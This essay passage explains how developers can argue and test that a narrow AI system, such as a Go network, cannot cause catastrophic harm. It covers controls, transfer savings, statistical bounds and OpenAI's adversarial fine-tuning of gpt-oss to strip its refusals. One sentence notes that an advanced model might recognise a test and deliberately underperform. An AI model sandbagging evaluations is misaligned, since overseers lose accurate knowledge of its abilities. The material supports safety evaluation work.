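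| Transfer | Training on the task gives no advantage at T | The system beats an untrained network at T |
| Adaptation | Adaptation within budget B does not bring success at T up to rate r | An adapted version reaches rate r |
| Domain | Perfect performance of the task harms nobody, even with the objective reversed | Someone finds a harmful use, as the drug-discovery researchers did |

A developer doesn't have to rely on all five, but should mark the ones that the claim needs.

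### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe several kinds for AI. One is the inability argument, that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. They compare this to arguing that a robber can't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant.

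To make such an argument, testers first list the ways the system could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks that are safe to run and that any system capable of the harm should be able to do. The developer has to show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them, that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it existed, and that the system won't gain the ability during use. The developer also has to argue that the testers were about as inventive as real attackers.

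The narrowness claim is usually an inability argument without the tests. Developers infer what the system can't do from how they trained it. This reasoning and testing work best together. Testers can't think of every way to do harm, but a reason such as "it has never encountered a computer" also applies to attacks that nobody has imagined. Reasoning about training can be wrong, though, and a test can expose the error.

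*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments at first and need other arguments as their systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues also think inability arguments can be strong but will not work for very capable systems. This limit matters less for a Go program, because improving at Go is unlikely to teach it about anything else.

Testers sometimes can't give a system the dangerous task itself, so *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) separates direct inability arguments, in which the system fails the task, from indirect ones, in which it lacks a skill the task requires. For example, a system that can't model what people believe would probably be poor at manipulating them.

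An indirect argument fails if a system could cause the harm without the missing skill. DeepMind assumed that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues responded by pointing to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. Similarly, a developer who argues that a Go network can't attack computers because it can't read would have to show that such attacks require reading.

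### Running the test

Before testing, the developer should record, for each task, the probability that the system will beat its controls and the margin that will count as beating them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also recommends registering the sampling method and decision rules in advance. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, registered their plan before auditing thousands of academic evaluations of language models. Comparing predictions with results over several systems would show how far to trust a developer's judgment, which is useful because researchers failed to foresee emergent misalignment.

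The tasks should range from similar to the training task to very different from it, and the developer should keep them out of all training and tuning. A Go network might play Go on a smaller board, then play Othello, then solve mazes and finally plan an attack on a simulated computer network. An advantage that shrinks at each step and is gone by the mazes is better evidence about the Go network's ability to plan the attack than a single failure at the last step. Clymer and colleagues also recommend testing easier versions of the dangerous task to measure how far the system is from succeeding, which they call the margin of safety.

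Each task needs several comparisons.

| Compare the system with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The same system before narrow training | What the narrow training added |
| A network of the same design with random weights | How much all earlier training helps |
| A similar network trained equally long on an unrelated task | Whether any training would have had the same effect |
| A system that definitely has the dangerous ability | Whether the test can detect the ability |

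The first two comparisons are the same for a network trained from scratch but very different for a fine-tuned language model. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with its base model would leave out everything pretraining contributed.

The developer should test all these systems first as they are, then after equal training on the dangerous task. The adaptation premise depends on how much practice the earlier training saves:

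saving = 1 − (practice the system needs) / (practice a fresh network needs)

Both amounts are the practice needed to reach the same score. If the system needs 4 million practice steps and a fresh network needs 5 million, the saving is 20%. The developer can calculate the same ratio for compute. A negative saving means the earlier training slowed learning. If the fresh network never reaches the score, the developer can report only a minimum saving. Hernandez and colleagues' measure of transferred data expresses this advantage as an amount of extra data.

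Three precautions follow from the transfer experiments. The developer should tune the fresh network's starting weights carefully, because poor ones can make earlier training look more useful than it was. Some runs should keep only part of the trained network, since retraining all of it can hide a useful part. Each comparison needs perhaps ten runs from different random starting points, because networks can learn a skill at very different times.

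Finally, the developer should repeat the comparison at several network sizes and with narrower and broader training data. A saving of 2% in a small network, 5% in one ten times larger and 12% in one a hundred times larger would be a reason to worry about the next version, even if all three networks were harmless. If broader data increases the saving, the claim should specify how broad the data can become before someone has to repeat the test.

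### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss, a general language model that anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before its release. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

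Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing harmful requests. They also trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking, with access to a computer terminal. For the hacking training, they used high-school and college-level challenges, along with some uncategorised ones. They used a separate set to decide when to stop training and saved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

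OpenAI compared gpt-oss before and after this training with its o3 model and with other downloadable models. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. On most of the biology tests, at least one other downloadable model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

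The comparison with other downloadable models measures what a release adds to attackers' options, not whether the system has the ability. A Go network might learn hacking 20% faster than an untrained network and still be useless to an attacker who can download a better language model for free.

OpenAI also tracked a third danger, AI that can improve itself, but the researchers did not test for it. They judged that gpt-oss was not close to high capability in this area and that a little more training was unlikely to change this. That judgment may well have been right, but it relies on an untested adaptation premise. They also did not compare the model with an untrained network, though nobody doubts that pretraining helps a general model.

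### Systems without a language interface

A Go network can't take a request to plan a cyberattack, but a tester can replace its input and output layers with ones that fit the task, freeze everything in between and train only the new layers. The tester should also train the same new layers on a frozen network with random weights, because they might learn part of the task on their own. If the Go network does better, something it learned has transferred. Training all the weights then tests the adaptation premise. Encoding the attack as a Go position would take less work, but a failure might only mean that the encoding was poor.

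*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of this kind on a smaller version of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. The researchers fine-tuned it on sequences from such viruses to see how well it could learn what the original data lacked. They also measured how well it predicted the effects of mutations before and after this training, using both the probabilities it assigned to sequences and probes of its internal activity. They used only probes to test its predictions of how harmful a virus would be.

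Probes are useful for checking the data and solution premises because they can find information that never reaches the output, such as correct moves that a chess network computed and then discarded. The tester needs the same checks as the Sokoban study, which compared its probes with probes trained on the raw input and altered the network's activity to see whether its behaviour changed. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may store the information in a form that the probe can't detect.

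### What 300 failures prove

Suppose a system fails all 300 attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate were 1%, the probability of 300 independent failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use a shortcut to estimate this bound. After more than 30 operations without a particular complication, the upper bound on the complication's rate is 3 divided by the number of operations.

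A rate of 1% can still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise success. The table shows the chance of at least one success in 500 tries if the true rate is at the upper bound.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 500 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 4.9% |

So a developer who expects an attacker to try 500 times and wants to keep the attacker's chance of success below 5% needs almost 30,000 clean attempts, not 300. Kaur concludes that no affordable benchmark can provide enough evidence for sufficiently rare harms, so developers must rely on other evidence. This could include reasons based on the system's training, such as the data premise.

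These bounds assume independent attempts. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks give fewer than 300 independent trials, because a system that fails a task once will probably fail it again. If all ten attempts at a task always had the same result, there would be only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 9.5%. According to Kaur, an expert who spends a week adjusting a hundred prompts in response to the model's answers has run one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again independently.

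The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test and the effort put into them. If real attackers use different tasks or better tools, 300 failures don't bound their success rate unless we also assume that the test resembles what they will do.

Running the testing procedure on a system known to have the ability shows how much weight to give a failure. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and wrongly reports success with 10% of acceptable ones. It therefore fails with 10% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, so a failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model. If the procedure wrongly reported success with 85% of acceptable models, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with one. For the Go test, a developer could briefly train a network on the simulated attack, then train it on Go, and check that the procedure can recover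 the attack skill.

### Failures that do not show inability

A system can also fail a test because testers used it badly. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test called Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it further, it beat the human experts' score, so the earlier zero was not evidence of inability.

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim without details of the prompts, tools and settings describes only one test configuration. Among the papers on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether the models' reasoning was switched on. Small handicaps also compound, so if nine aspects of a test each reduced performance by 10% independently, only 39% of the system's performance would remain. This figure is only an illustration, because in practice the effects interact.

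Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning on practice tasks until further effort brings little gain. Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best way to bring out an ability, but warn that it can fail if the system would solve the task differently from a human. An advanced language model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which is not a concern with a Go network.

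Even a well-run benchmark may not measure the ability in question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-replication. It assessed whether each test measured the intended property, covered all of it and would predict behaviour in real use. None rated highly on predicting behaviour in real use. A fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly.

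The comparison with people can be unreliable too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which adapts DeepMind's argument, lists noisy human baselines as an open problem and notes that the comparison reversed on two of five tasks. It also objects that the argument's two inability claims rely on the same kind of proxy test, so one flaw could undermine both. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support for inability on the tested tasks but only weak support for inability in real use. A developer should therefore use at least two different kinds of test and word the claim no more broadly than the results justify.

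### Two invented cases

The systems and all the numbers in these two cases are invented to show how to use the form.

| Part of the claim | Go network | Code-repair model |
|---|---|---|
| System | 20 million random starting weights, then trained only on Go against itself | A downloadable language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned only on 40,000 code repairs and given a terminal |
| Dangerous task | Plan an attack on a simulated network of 50 computers | Write working exploits for 300 software flaws absent from its training data |
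| Permitted adaptation | New input and output layers, $1,000 of computing | Better prompts and tools, 100 attempts per flaw, $10,000 of further training |
| Premises it needs | Data, transfer, adaptation, domain | Transfer, adaptation, domain |
| Controls | Untrained network; network trained on photographs | Base model; base model fine-tuned to summarise text |
| Tasks from near to far | Go on a smaller board, Othello, mazes, simulated attack | New bugs, unfamiliar programming languages, spotting security flaws, exploits |
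| Refuting result | Over 5% success, or a saving of 25% on an easier attack with five computers | Exploits for more than 1% of the flaws |
| Predicted chance of refutation | 1% | 80% |

The Go claim does not depend on the solution premise, because the network may well have learned to look ahead. The developer measures the saving on an easier attack because a fresh network could not learn the full attack within the budget.

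Suppose the Go network needs 90% less practice than a fresh network to play on a smaller board, 30% less for Othello, 3% less for mazes and 2% less for the easier attack. Across ten runs of that attack, the plausible range is from 5% more practice to 9% less. No version succeeds more than 1% of the time against 50 computers. These results are consistent with the claim for these tasks and this budget. If the network trained on photographs had also needed 30% less practice for Othello, the developer would have no reason to attribute that gain to Go.

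Suppose the code-repair model's base model writes exploits for six of the 300 flaws, or 2%. That result is enough to refute the claim, and the developer could have obtained it before fine-tuning. After the code-repair training, the model succeeds on 18 flaws, while the copy trained on summaries succeeds on five. The difference between six and 18 would arise by chance only about once in 50 tests, so the code-repair training has probably added to the danger.

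The developer can't defend the claim by pointing out that all 40,000 training tasks were harmless repairs. The model needs the same tests as a general model, including tests for abilities unrelated to code, such as manipulation. The weaker claim that fine-tuning added nothing to what people could already do with the base model would also fail.

### When a cheap screen is enough

Most narrow systems don't justify all this work. A developer can start with four questions:

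1. Did every part of the system start from random weights?
2. Can the developer list all the training data and confirm that it contains nothing relevant to a dangerous task?
3. Would the task be harmless even if the system did it perfectly or with the objective reversed?
4. Will the system stop learning once in use and have no access to outside tools?

If all four answers are yes, the chance that the claim is false is probably too small to justify a full test. A Go program would pass, but the parcel company's chatbot would fail on the first question and the drug-discovery program on the third. A system that fails may still be safe, but the developer needs a better reason than the system's purpose to say so.

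The screen relies on the same reasoning as the narrowness claim, so someone should occasionally check that reasoning with a full test. One careful experiment on a Go network could cover many similar programs. It might not cost much, since researchers have retrained small language models for a few hundred dollars or less.

If a system fails the screen, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest ways of causing harm first. A system that can't help with a basic cyberattack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This order is less safe for specialised systems, because one may design a toxic molecule that few chemists could design and still fail at basic laboratory planning. For these systems, the developer should first test the step closest to what the system does best.

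Even after a system passes the screen, researchers should repeat it if the system gets new training data, a different base model or a new tool.
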